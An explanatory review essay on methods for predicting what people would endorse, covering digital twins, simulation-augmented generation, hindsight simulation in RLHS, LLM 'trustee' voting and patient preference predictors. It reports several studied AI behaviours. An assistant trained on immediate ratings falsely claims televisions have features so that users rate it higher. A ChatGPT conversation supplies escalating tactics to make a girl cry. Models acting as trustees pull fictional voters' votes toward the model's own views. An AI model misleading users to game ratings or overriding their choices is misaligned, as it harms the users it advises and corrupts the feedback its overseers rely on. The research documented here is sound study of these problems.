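A system can also consult simulations of other people when it answers. In *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice*, Milli and colleagues (2026) propose this for questions about what someone ought to do or think, where they worry that a model will steer users toward its own conclusions. In their scheme, simulation-augmented generation (SAGE), a model first picks a suitable population, which the user may be able to change. It then asks simulated members of that population for their views, combines these into an answer, and discloses whom it consulted and how representative the answer is.

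*Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether there should be mandatory military service. The model might choose the user's country as the population. A designer could build simulations of a thousand of its inhabitants, but querying them all for each question would take too long, so SAGE includes a step that selects a few, and the answer then depends heavily on which ones it selects.

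A designer who used SAGE to predict whether the app user endorses her habit would be assuming that she resembles the people it simulates. If six in ten of them would endorse such a habit, that is a useful starting estimate, but she may or may not endorse hers. Milli and colleagues instead intend the user to read the range of views and then decide for herself. Used that way, SAGE does not predict her endorsement, although inaccurate simulations could still mislead her about what others think.

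### An assistant's own inference

In most conversations an assistant has only the user's messages and its training to go on, with no survey of the user or simulated population to consult. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, nonetheless includes something like an endorsement test. It says Claude should not encourage excessive reliance on itself, and that the only acceptable forms of reliance are those "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve their skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is not in their interest. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

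This makes the assistant itself the endorsement predictor, and it has to predict what the user would want on reflection. The default assumption is that a request is good evidence of this unless something suggests otherwise. That seems safe when an accountant asks for a script, but less safe when a student asks for a tenth essay outline and never mentions wanting to learn to write, because the student could be making a considered choice or following a habit they would regret. Anthropic also cautions Claude against assuming too much about what users "really" want, and tells it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Asking is better in the student's case, but it brings back the drawbacks that led designers to use prediction.

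*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI has used language models to search finished ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user's mood got worse, and then to judge whether the assistant did something to cause it. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain breaches of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models' behaviour. Some users had complained openly, but the AI judges also identified problems that users did not seem to have noticed. In one conversation, a user wanted help making a girl cry, and the assistant supplied increasingly aggressive tactics. The user's growing anxiety about whether she would reply drew attention to the conversation.

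When a judge flags a harm that the user has missed, it objects on the user's behalf, on the assumption that the user would object if they understood what had happened. Sheahan tested the judges against labels from human experts and found that more capable models agreed with the experts more closely, with GPT-5 ahead of the older o3 and o1. Nobody asked the users whether they agreed. The method also starts from worsening moods, so it is likely to miss changes that users enjoy. For example, the judges would have no reason to examine Bob in his influenced state, because he is delighted with his conspiracy theories.

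### How closely twins match real people

Digital twins are the most tested of these methods, and their headline results look good. Park and colleagues had participants answer questions twice, two weeks apart, from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. People don't always give the same answers twice, so the researchers divided each twin's accuracy by the participant's own consistency. A score of 1 means that the twin matched the participant's original answers as well as the participant did two weeks later. Twins built from interviews scored 0.83, twins built from surveys 0.82, and twins built from both 0.86. A model given only demographics scored 0.74.

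Results for individual questions, from twins running on GPT-4o, are more uneven. When asked whether men are better suited emotionally to politics than women, the twins gave their participants' answers 78 percent of the time, or 0.88 after normalization, but the correlation between twins' and participants' answers was only 0.28. Correlation here measures how well differences among the twins' answers match differences among the participants' answers. The correlation was 0.14 for a question on spending on highways and bridges, and 0.67 for one on spending to improve conditions for Black Americans.

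In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test. They recruited 1,784 participants from Twin-2K-500 across 19 new studies, on subjects such as privacy, politics, hiring algorithms and news sharing, and compared their answers on 164 outcomes with their twins' answers. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between the person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the scale's range. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. They also tested the same model with less information, and used random answers as a baseline.

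| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the model over 500 of a person's answers improved its accuracy by 0.014 compared with giving it no information about the person, and by a statistically insignificant 0.002 compared with giving it demographics. The answers improved correlation more, but it was still low enough that Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence. (The correlation is above zero even with no information about the person because some participants saw different versions of a question.) The twins did not estimate averages especially well either. Their average answers differed from the human averages by about a third of a standard deviation,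 roughly the error from surveying ten people.

An accuracy of 0.75 is less impressive than it sounds. If people's answers were spread evenly along a sliding scale, a model could score 0.75 with no information about them by always choosing the midpoint.

Kinzinger and Hartmann report the most favourable recent result. They built twins of 500 people from a German household panel, using up to several hundred of each person's answers, and tested them on 183 other questions from the same panel. The best accuracy was 78.8 percent and the best correlation was 0.590. The model was more accurate when given the raw questions and answers than when given a written summary of the person. Letting it reason before answering improved the correlation without changing accuracy.

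The choice of questions probably explains part of the gap between 0.590 and 0.197. The panel covers subjects such as work, family, household equipment and time use, and a person's answers on these often follow from one another. Peng and colleagues wrote many of their questions for new studies, some with unfamiliar material. Asking users whether they approve of how a feed has changed them is closer to Peng and colleagues' test, unless the twin's data already include similar questions.

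The studies also measure different correlations. Park and colleagues' overall figures, which are much higher than 0.197, compare a twin's answers with its human's across many questions. A twin can score well on that measure by reproducing preferences that almost everyone shares. Peng and colleagues measure correlation across people on a single question. Zhang and Ma calculated both for a range of newer models on Twin-2K-500. Correlations across a person's answers were medium to large, but most correlations across people were below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no better than chance. A designer who wants to know which users would object to a shift needs the correlation across people.

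### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues found five patterns in the twins' errors. The first, which they call insufficient individuation, is that the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average a twin's answer was closer to the answer from the model with no personal information than to its own human's. The second is stereotyping, since the twins' answers were even closer to those of the model that had only demographics. The third is uneven accuracy. Twins were more accurate for people with more education and income and for political moderates, so a platform that relied on them would make more mistakes about its poorer users.

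The last two distortions bear directly on endorsement. The fourth is ideological bias, including a tendency to favour technology. The twins' answers were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than those of the people they modelled, and rated targeted advertising as less of an intrusion on privacy. If the same bias extends to recommender systems, twins will approve of what a feed has done to people more often than the people would. The fifth distortion is hyper-rationality. Twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly, and were more likely than people to report choosing what they watch in order to influence later recommendations. A predictor with this distortion would treat someone who scrolls absent-mindedly as if she were managing her feed on purpose, and might conclude that she endorses the result.

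Correlations were higher than average for questions about people's dealings with technology, which is encouraging. But they were lower for questions where people might want to give a socially acceptable answer, and for questions that asked for a positive or negative evaluation. A question about whether someone endorses their own habits asks for such an evaluation, and people might want to give a socially acceptable answer to it.

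Peng and colleagues found little improvement when they replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and others, though better models may still reduce these errors. The best correlation they obtained was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness set to zero. Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, attributes much of the failure to the use of chat assistants, whose training suppresses the variety and ambiguity of real human responses. Kang instead uses base models, which have only learned to continue text, and gives them invented life stories. With these stories, the models reproduced the distribution of answers in national opinion surveys more closely than earlier methods did.

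This supports Kang's diagnosis for populations, but an endorsement predictor has to answer for a particular user, and the life stories belong to invented people whom Kang matches to real ones by demographics. Peng and colleagues tried basing twins on Centaur, a model trained on human behaviour in experiments. It did worse than GPT, though they suggest this may be because Centaur is built on an older model.

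### Low error without the individual

A twin can be close to the right answer for reasons that have nothing to do with the person. To test for this, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four language models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models fill in a 60-question personality questionnaire as each person. They compared the resulting scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, with the person's real scores. As controls, they had the models fill in the questionnaire without any posts, and also drew scores at random from a large survey population.

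For openness, a trait that includes curiosity and imagination, the model Gemma was off by an average of 0.49 points with a person's posts and 0.47 without them. Random draws were off by 0.68, so a designer who compared Gemma only with random draws would have wrongly concluded that it was using knowledge of individuals. The posts did help in some cases. When another model, Llama, answered the whole questionnaire at once, the posts reduced its error on agreeableness from 1.33 to 0.68.

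The posts modestly reduced GPT-4's average error for openness, from 0.58 to 0.50, but the error was about 1.1 for the least open quarter of people and about 0.2 for the most open quarter. Most people in the sample scored high on openness, so a model that rates nearly everyone as open will have a low average error but be badly wrong about the exceptions. Di Cursi and colleagues used small or fairly old models, and stronger ones may infer more from the same posts, but their objection to average error applies to any model. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) likewise warns that a simulated person can sound personal and plausible while getting the real person's answers wrong.

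The exceptions matter a great deal for endorsement, because people who object to a shift may be a small minority. Suppose a feed has changed the tastes of 1,000 users, and 100 of them would object if asked. A predictor flags 50 users as objectors, of whom 20 would actually object.

| | Would object | Would approve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor flags an objection | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Predictor gives approval | 80 | 870 | 950 |
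| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The predictor is right about 20 + 870 = 890 users, which is an accuracy of 89 percent. For yes-or-no answers, Peng and colleagues' measure of accuracy gives the same figure. The correlation between predictions and real answers is

(20 × 870 − 30 × 80) / √(50 × 950 × 100 × 900) ≈ 0.23

which is about the best that Peng and colleagues achieved. Both numbers are correct. Accuracy is high because most users approve and the predictor usually predicts approval. The correlation is low because the predictor is poor at identifying who objects, and it misses 80 of the 100 objectors.

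A designer who chose by accuracy would pick a predictor that approved on behalf of everyone. It would be 90 percent accurate, one point better than the other predictor, but it would be useless because it would find no objectors.

The weak signal is still useful for choosing whom to ask. A flagged user has a 40 percent chance of being an objector, four times the average, so a designer who can ask only 50 people should ask the 50 flagged users. The predictor is much less useful as a replacement for asking. Among the 950 users it approves for, 8.4 percent would object, compared with 10 percent of all users. It also halves the apparent number of objectors, from 100 to 50, which could make the feed look acceptable to a company that tolerates a 5 percent objection rate.

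### Present answers and reflective verdicts

In these twin studies, people answered a survey without extra information about the subject or a week to think it over. Their answers reflect what they thought at the time rather than what they would conclude on reflection, and dividing a twin's accuracy by people's consistency does not change that. If the app user felt the same passing guilt on two Sundays, her answers would be perfectly consistent, and a twin with a normalized accuracy of 1 would reproduce those guilty answers.

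Predicting what a person would endorse on reflection will usually be harder, because the predictor has to estimate both the person's present view and how information or time would change it, and data on such changes are scarce. Sometimes reflection makes the task easier by bringing people into agreement. Railton's dehydrated traveler craves milk and another might crave beer, but a model with the medical facts can predict that both would choose clear fluids once they understood their condition. But whether an hour of videos is a good use of an evening rarely depends on a single fact like this.

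The studies compare the twins with people's ordinary answers, so they cannot distinguish a twin that correctly predicts what someone would say on reflection from a twin that is simply wrong about them. In a scenario that Zhang and Ma used, about 45 percent of people typically refuse a vaccine because they would rather risk harm from doing nothing than from acting. Five of the models refused between 0.2 and 9.4 percent of the time. Perhaps many of the people who refused would change their minds after thinking about the numbers, which would bring them closer to the models' hyper-rational answers. The twins' bias in favour of technology could also be mistaken for better judgement.

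The studies also cover attitudes that people already hold, not changes in them. Zhang and Ma tested whether twins respond to the passage of time, using a survey that followed Americans through the COVID-19 pandemic. Telling the models the date, the state of the pandemic or recent events made little difference to how well they predicted people's answers, even though the models generally recognized the dates and events. DeepSeek V4-Flash's accuracy, for example, stayed between 0.765 and 0.770.

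To predict whether a user would endorse a shift that took six months, a predictor has to keep track of the user over those months. If a designer builds a twin of Bob from an interview he gave before he saw any conspiracy theories, the twin will at best give the natural Bob's verdict. If the designer updates it with Bob's latest posts, it will lean toward the influenced Bob's verdict. The preference state used to judge the shift therefore depends on the date of the data, even if the designer never considered which state to use.

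## Simulating the outcome before judging it

A digital twin that reproduces a person's present answers also reproduces the mistaken expectations behind them. A customer may be pleased with a shopping assistant's advice to buy a television only because she expects it to do something it can't. If she sees how the purchase turns out before giving her verdict, she can correct that mistake herself. In *hindsight simulation*, a model simulates the likely results of an AI system's action, and the evaluator judges the action only after seeing them.

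Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, turned the idea into a training method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. They argue that a simulator can make mistakes and still improve the feedback, as long as the assistant under training cannot influence those mistakes. This is the best technical argument so far for simulating an outcome before a user judges it.

### Why early ratings reward false hope

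To train an assistant on human feedback, developers usually have people compare pairs of responses, train a reward model to predict which response they prefer, and then use reinforcement learning to adjust the assistant to score well with the reward model. People usually give this feedback right after the conversation. But the value of advice depends mostly on what happens when somebody follows it, so they have to guess how that will go, and their guess depends on what the assistant has just told them. The assistant can therefore earn a higher rating either by giving better advice or by making the evaluator more hopeful about the outcome.

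In one of Liang and colleagues' test conversations, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three sets on sale had it. An assistant trained on immediate ratings told the customer that two of them did. The researchers score such conversations by what the customer ends up with. Buying nothing scores 0, buying an unsuitable item scores −1, and a suitable purchase scores the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid. An evaluator who believes the false claim expects a purchase to score up to 1, but it would actually score −1, which is worse than the 0 for an honest answer that leads to no purchase.

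Liang and colleagues express the difference between the two kinds of feedback with two averages. Let z be the user's state of mind after the conversation and s the true state of the world (such as which sets have 8K). Let EU(s, z) be the value the user can expect if the world is in state s and they act as someone in state of mind z would.

- Foresight value: the average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from what a person in state of mind z believes
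- Hindsight value: the average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from what the simulator's information implies

The conversation affects the foresight value by changing what the user does and how well the evaluator expects that to turn out. The first effect should count, since advice that leads to a bad purchase is bad advice. The second effect lets an assistant gain from false claims, and using the hindsight value removes that effect.

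In practice the method has five steps:

1. The assistant talks with a user, who may be real or simulated.
2. The user makes a decision, such as buying the second television.
3. A *world model*, which can be another language model, generates the result of that decision. Leaving the conversation out of its prompt keeps the assistant's claims from affecting the result.
4. The evaluator, a person or a language model, considers two such interactions together with their results and chooses the better one.
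5. The assistant trains on these choices.

An earlier version of *RLHS* described the remedy as delaying human feedback. Simulating the outcome avoids the wait and spares real people the consequences of bad advice from a partly trained assistant.

### How much error the method tolerates

Suppose the simulator gets a television's resolution wrong in a fraction e of cases, regardless of what the assistant said about it. A customer buys an unsuitable set after the assistant makes a false claim. The evaluator sees the bad result with probability 1 − e and scores it −1, or sees an imaginary good result with probability e and scores it at most 1. The average score is therefore at most 2e − 1. An honest answer leads to no purchase and scores 0, so the false claim can score higher on average only if e is above one half. If the simulator is wrong 30 percent of the time, many judgments will be wrong,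 but the false claim will average at most −0.4, so training will still favour honesty.

This tolerance depends on the errors being scattered. If the simulator always predicts 8K for one brand, then e is 1 for that brand and the assistant gets the full reward for recommending it. The assistant cannot change what the simulator predicts for a given television, but it can influence which television the customer buys. Keeping the simulator separate therefore removes the reward for misleading the evaluator, but not the reward for steering customers toward products that the simulator overrates. This problem grows with the strength of the optimization.

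Liang and colleagues also prove a theorem, which concerns a different imperfection. No simulation can run forever, so they ask what happens if it stops after N steps. They assume that the reward at each step lies between r_min and r_max, that each further step into the future counts for less by a factor γ below 1, and that the evaluator is noisily rational, like the users in the choice formula for feeds. If D is the true difference in value between two courses of events, the probability that the evaluator prefers the first lies between

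σ(β(D − ε)) and σ(β(D + ε)), where ε = γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

β measures the evaluator's consistency, and σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. If γ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, ordinary feedback (N = 0) gives an ε of 9. This falls to 3.1 when N is 10 and to 0.05 when N is 50. With enough hindsight, the evaluator's choices become almost as good as those of someone who could see the whole future.

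The formula for ε has no term for errors in the simulator's predictions, so the theorem supports looking further ahead but doesn't show that inaccurate predictions are harmless. Liang and colleagues stress that the benefit remains even when the AI's own world model generates the outcomes. They base this claim on the separation between the simulator and the conversation, and on experiments.

### Shopping, restaurants and courses

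Liang and colleagues tested the method in three simulated advice services: an online shop, a restaurant guide and a course adviser. In each conversation the user chose among three options, each with a price and eight features. The assistant could see the full table of features, but the user had to ask about them. The table marked some features as "not specified", which gave the assistant a chance to invent an answer.

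The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models from Meta. The larger Llama-3.1-70B acted as the user, the simulator and the evaluator, though some additional runs used the assistant's own model as the simulator. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each service. They trained some assistants with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses trial and error scored by a reward model, and others with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on the comparisons.

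Training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction and lowered the real value of the advice in all three services. The worst case was Llama-2-7B in the shop, trained with PPO. Its average rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' average outcome was −0.71. Since no outcome can be worse than −1, at least 71 percent of customers must have bought something that did not meet their requirement. With simulated hindsight, the average outcome rose to 0.18 and ratings stayed high. PPO produced a wider gap between satisfaction and outcome than DPO, and hindsight narrowed the gap for both.

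The researchers then recruited 200 people online to shop with one of two assistants based on Llama-3-8B and trained with DPO. Each person received a requirement, such as 8K resolution. They rated the assistant once after deciding and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, although people who bought nothing got no new information before the second rating. Buyers could then return the item, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

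| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result, 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result, 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the outcome, −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The second rating and real value each differ between the two assistants by about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for a study of this kind. The first row matters just as much to a designer, because anyone who compared the assistants by their immediate ratings would have found almost no difference and leaned slightly toward the one that misled people.

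These participants learned the truth about their purchases, so the study is a good test of training on simulated results against real ones. The simulator's task was easy, though, because it only had to predict whether a product had a certain feature, and the experimenters had supplied both the requirement and the answer.

Liang and colleagues also compared their AI evaluator with people. In ten scenarios, with 30 participants each, the evaluator always preferred the same shop as the majority, and 95 percent of its purchasing decisions matched those of participants. With only ten scenarios, an evaluator that agreed with the majority 74 percent of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of a perfect score. Comparing the evaluator with the majority also leaves out the participants who disagreed, and digital twins do worst at telling such people apart.

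The training had effects outside the shop. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often elicit popular falsehoods, assistants trained on hindsight in the shop alone answered more accurately than those trained on immediate ratings. On TrustLLM's tests for made-up information, hindsight training raised Llama-3-8B's average score from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate ratings lowered it to 0.43. Perhaps an assistant that stops making up product features also makes up less on other subjects. But both benchmarks measure truthfulness, so they are weak evidence of whether a model has become better at predicting what users would endorse.

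### When the user is part of the outcome

In Liang and colleagues' formulas, the user's preferences θ stay fixed from the conversation to the end of the simulation, although beliefs and moods may change. This assumption suits the purchase of a television, which does not change what its buyer wanted from it. An endorsement test is meant for cases in which θ changes, so the simulator has to predict how the user's preferences will change as well as how the product will perform.

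Suppose an assistant offers to send a user a political digest every morning. Most people like her would read it for ten minutes, which she would value at +1. But a share p of such people would become absorbed in political arguments for hours a day, which she would value at −5 by her current standards. The digest's average value is (1 − p) − 5p = 1 − 6p, so it does more harm than good if p exceeds one in six. If p is really 0.3, the average is −0.8. But if people become absorbed in only one in ten simulated runs, the evaluator's average score is +0.4, and training teaches the assistant to promote the digest.

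This example meets the conditions for hindsight simulation, since the assistant has made no false claims, the simulator has not seen the conversation, and the evaluator has scored every result correctly. The error comes entirely from the drift forecast. Checking p means following real readers for months, whereas a shop can check a simulated television against its specifications. Language models may also be poor at this kind of forecast, since Zhang and Ma's twins gained little from knowing the date or recent events.

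A long horizon is better under the theorem, because ε shrinks as N grows. But a longer simulation also gives the person more time to change and the simulator more steps to get wrong. This hardly matters in the shop, where one step reveals whether the item is suitable. Simulating half a year of morning digests takes many steps, and each forecast starts from the one before. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query may not capture results that unfold over several stages, and suggest simulations that adapt as the interaction continues.

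The evaluator in the digest example also judged by the user's starting preferences. A designer could ask the simulated later user instead, but that user may have become absorbed in politics and be glad of it, as the influenced Bob was. Seeing the results also doesn't settle which reactions count as mistakes. The woman who deletes her video app on Sundays already knows what her evenings are like, so she would learn little from a simulation of another year of them.

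Hindsight simulation therefore corrects one part of the predicted verdict, the evaluator's expectations about the world. Those expectations are the source of error when someone asks for a product, a restaurant or a piece of code and knows what they need from it. The simulation helps much less when the model must also work out what would be good for the person.

### Voting for someone's long-term good

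In political theory, a *delegate* votes as the people they represent would vote, while a *trustee* votes for what they judge to be best. Edmund Burke defended the trustee role in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that a representative owes them his judgment as well as his hard work. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in each role.

The researchers had GPT-4o invent 100 Americans with varied backgrounds and write a biography of each. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) then voted on proposals on behalf of these people. Ten of the proposals were on contested matters, such as immigration and the minimum wage. Another five were on subjects where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and water fluoridation. Each proposal also appeared in a version with the opposite meaning. The researchers also recorded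 how each model voted without a biography and treated this as its default view.

As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it scored how good each result would be for the person, from 0 to 100, in the short term and in the long term. A formula then combined the two scores:

total = (1 − w) × short-term score + w × long-term score

The weight w runs from 0 to 1, and the vote goes to the option with the higher total. In a second version, the model scored six successive five-year periods, and the formula discounted the later ones.

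One of the invented voters, Maria, is a Republican who cares for her elderly parents. As her delegate, Claude voted against universal healthcare. As her trustee, it scored universal healthcare 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, because the change might be disruptive but her parents will need more care as they age. It scored the alternative 75 and 50. The totals are equal when w is one half, so the designer who sets w decides Maria's vote, which changes from no to yes once the long term counts for more than the short term.

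GPT-4o predicted that Margaret, another Republican, would vote against a government pension for everyone over 65 because she believes in self-reliance. As her trustee, it scored the pension at 85 and 90 and no pension at 50 and 40, so her vote becomes yes at every value of w, the weight on the long term. Her vote changed because the model was scoring how much she would benefit instead of predicting what she would choose, and its reasoning as trustee covered her finances and health but not her belief in self-reliance. A reflective verdict would take that belief into account unless reflection led her to give it up, so the trustee's vote is a poor substitute for that verdict, even if the model is right about her finances.

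Where experts agree, the trustee role seems to help. The models supported restrictions on carbon emissions for 75 percent of the voters when acting as delegates, and for nearly all when acting as trustees that favoured the long term. On contested proposals, the same change moved the votes toward each model's own default view, though unevenly across voters. Agreement with the default rose from 63 to 83 percent for GPT-4o and from 57 to 72 percent for Claude Sonnet.

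| Voters | Votes matching the model's default, as delegate | As long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

The trustee role cuts the gap between these Democratic and Republican voters by two thirds, from 73 points to 24. It has the largest effect on the votes of people who disagree with the model.

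Better agreement with experts may have the same cause. The models' default views matched the expert position almost everywhere on the five expert subjects, so a model that replaced the voter's opinion with its own would look like a wise trustee on those subjects and a biased one on others. To tell judgment from bias, researchers would need subjects on which the model's default is wrong. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge the overlap but have no such subjects.

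The scores can also be unstable. As a trustee, GPT-4o mini voted to raise tariffs on behalf of 97 percent of the voters, and to keep tariffs low on behalf of all of them. Claude Sonnet's votes on the same pair were consistent. The researchers suspect that the smaller model is not capable enough to estimate such benefits reliably. All four models are now old, but greater capability may not remove the bias toward a model's own views, since the two larger models in this experiment generally moved further from their delegate votes than the smaller ones.

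All the voters were fictional, so nobody can say whether the delegates predicted their votes correctly or whether the trustees served them well. Real people might approve of some of the changed votes. Fulay and colleagues suggest testing whether people endorse a trustee's reasoning once they understand the trade-off. For a case like Maria's, that would mean finding Republicans who look after elderly parents, showing them the argument about the cost of care, and asking how they would vote.

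## Predicting the choices of patients who cannot be asked

Hospitals regularly have to make decisions for patients who cannot say what they want. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a married woman of 26 whose heart stopped, leaving her with severe brain damage. Six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on a feeding tube. She had left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagreed about what she would have wanted. Doctors, lawyers and philosophers have debated for decades how to work out what such patients would want, and since 2007 they have also debated whether an algorithm should help.

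### Substituted judgment

The usual standard is *substituted judgment*, under which a surrogate, normally a relative, is meant to choose what the patient would choose if able. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates this into a counterfactual question, what the patient would have decided in the present circumstances if they had capacity, and a moral claim, that acting on the answer is right. Someone who thinks the family's welfare should also count may reject the claim even if the surrogate answers the question correctly.

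*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) describes a widely accepted order of priority for surrogate decisions. The surrogate first follows any instructions the patient gave in advance, ideally in a written advance directive. Without them, the surrogate infers the patient's wishes from their values, past choices and remarks. If nobody knows anything about the patient's values, the surrogate chooses what would benefit the patient most. Many people never write a directive, and those who do often leave one too vague for the decision that arises.

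Substituted judgment also relies on the preferences the patient had when they were last able to decide. This convention settles which preferences to judge by, a question that Carroll and colleagues could not settle for Bob. It is easy to accept for an unconscious patient, who has no competing view, but harder for someone with dementia who once said they would never want to live that way and now seems content.

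### How well relatives predict

Researchers measure surrogates' accuracy by describing a hypothetical illness to a person who still has capacity and asking which treatment they would want. A relative separately predicts the answer. In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed such studies and found that surrogates were right about 68 percent of the time.

Surrogates' 68 percent accuracy is well above the 50 percent expected by chance in a choice between two treatments. Later descriptions are less favorable. Earp and colleagues call surrogates only slightly better than chance, and *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) calls them no more reliable than chance. But chance is too weak a comparison, because a stranger who knows what most people want can also beat it. In a national survey of older Swiss adults, Meier, Vilpert and colleagues found that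 65.2 percent would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. A stranger who answered "yes" for everyone in that survey would have been right nearly as often as surrogates usually are.

### Surveys and private messages as evidence

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*, a statistical model built on a large population survey. Respondents would report characteristics such as age, religion and education, describe their attitudes and experiences, and say which treatments they would want in various hypothetical situations. The model would use correlations between characteristics and preferences to predict what a patient who could not answer would want. Rid and Wendler envisaged three uses. The prediction could inform discussion between doctors and relatives, set a default that a surrogate could overrule simply by objecting, or set a stronger default that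 would hold unless there was compelling evidence that the patient's values were different.

For the woman on the feeding tube, the model would estimate what young women with similar backgrounds tend to want. Critics objected that this gives no information about her own values. Earp and colleagues responded with a *personalized patient preference predictor*, a language model that developers fine-tune, or train further, on one person's emails, posts, medical records and other personal data. Fine-tuning shifts the model's output toward the person's way of writing and, Earp and colleagues hope, their values. Developers could give medical records more weight than shopping history by training the model on them more often. People could also answer questions about hypothetical treatments while they are well. The model would then predict which treatment the patient would want, how sure they would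 be, and how much say they would want their family to have.

Neither kind of predictor has been used in patient care. In *Patient preference predictors revisited*, Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) say that no hospital had adopted one in the 18 years since the first proposal. They blame the design, which copies advance directives by producing a few general preferences and does not account for how intensive care decisions depend on timing and on the people involved.

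### Tests on real and synthetic patients

The best test on real people comes from Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025). In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, they trained three models on data from 1,811 participants in the Swiss survey to predict whether each would want resuscitation. One model used demographic data, another used information likely to appear in medical records, and the third added richer information about personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' own partners, and the best reached 70.6 percent accuracy.

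The comparison with partners is fair because the models and the partners predicted the answers of people in the same sample. But if about 65 percent of the sample wanted resuscitation, as Meier and colleagues found, the best model was only about five percentage points more accurate than predicting "yes" for everyone. Overall accuracy also does not show how often the model is right about the patients who would refuse resuscitation, just as it does not for the feed users who object to a shift.

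In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on choices between cancer treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of living a long time, limits on health and cost to the patient. The researchers generated 50 synthetic patients from the answers of real people with a history of cancer, each of which made 48 choices. Given 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20. It was right 70.5 percent of the time when the researchers used the same sample questions for every patient and 69.9 percent when they picked them at random. It was more accurate when the two treatments were more clearly different.

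In a separate experiment, predictions based on five sample choices by the same patient on the same subject were 53 percent accurate, little better than a coin toss. Accuracy rose to 64 percent with ten choices and then levelled off. Few people will have made even ten such choices before they lose capacity, unless somebody has asked them to for this purpose.

Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4's accuracy varied across patients with a standard deviation of 10.9 points when the questions were random. But if a predictor is right 70 percent of the time and each patient contributes 20 test questions, chance alone would produce a spread of about 10 points. The spread is therefore no evidence that GPT-4 understood some patients better than others. In a later abstract, the researchers describe such results of around 70 percent as predictions of average choices from people with similar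 preferences.

That abstract, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), reports a test with more varied patients. Cheng and colleagues generated 605 synthetic patients who each made six choices between two donor kidneys, weighing how long a kidney would work against the wait for it. GPT-4 predicted one of the choices with 75.5 percent accuracy after seeing one other choice by the same patient, and 80.0 percent after seeing five. The result is better, but the synthetic patients were noisily rational, like the simulated feed users. The test therefore leaves out systematic errors that real patients may make, such as panicking or misreading a probability.

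*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of real people's moral choices, gives reason for caution about language models in particular. Respondents decided which of two patients should receive a kidney, and language models tried to predict each respondent's decisions after seeing 20 examples. The examples brought little or no systematic improvement. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 examples correctly predicted 82 percent of decisions when respondents had to choose, so the examples evidently contained enough information about the individual that the language models did not use.

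A study from August 2026 trained a predictor on dilemmas and reported a higher figure for patients themselves, 81.7 percent accuracy, but it included only 12 pairs of patients and surrogates. If the predictor and the surrogates were equally good, the predictor would still do better in nine or more of the 12 pairs about 7 percent of the time by chance. It would have to do better in at least ten to pass the usual test of statistical significance, and even then 12 pairs could not show whether it works across different illnesses, faiths and ages.

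### Checking a prediction that nobody can confirm

If a model helps to diagnose a tumour, doctors can often find out later whether it was right. Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, point out that doctors cannot check predictions about end-of-life decisions in this way. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, agree and explain why. The patient may never have said what they would want, and doctors cannot ask them now. If doctors withhold treatment, the patient may die. A patient who recovers may answer differently than they would have before falling ill, because serious illness can change people profoundly.

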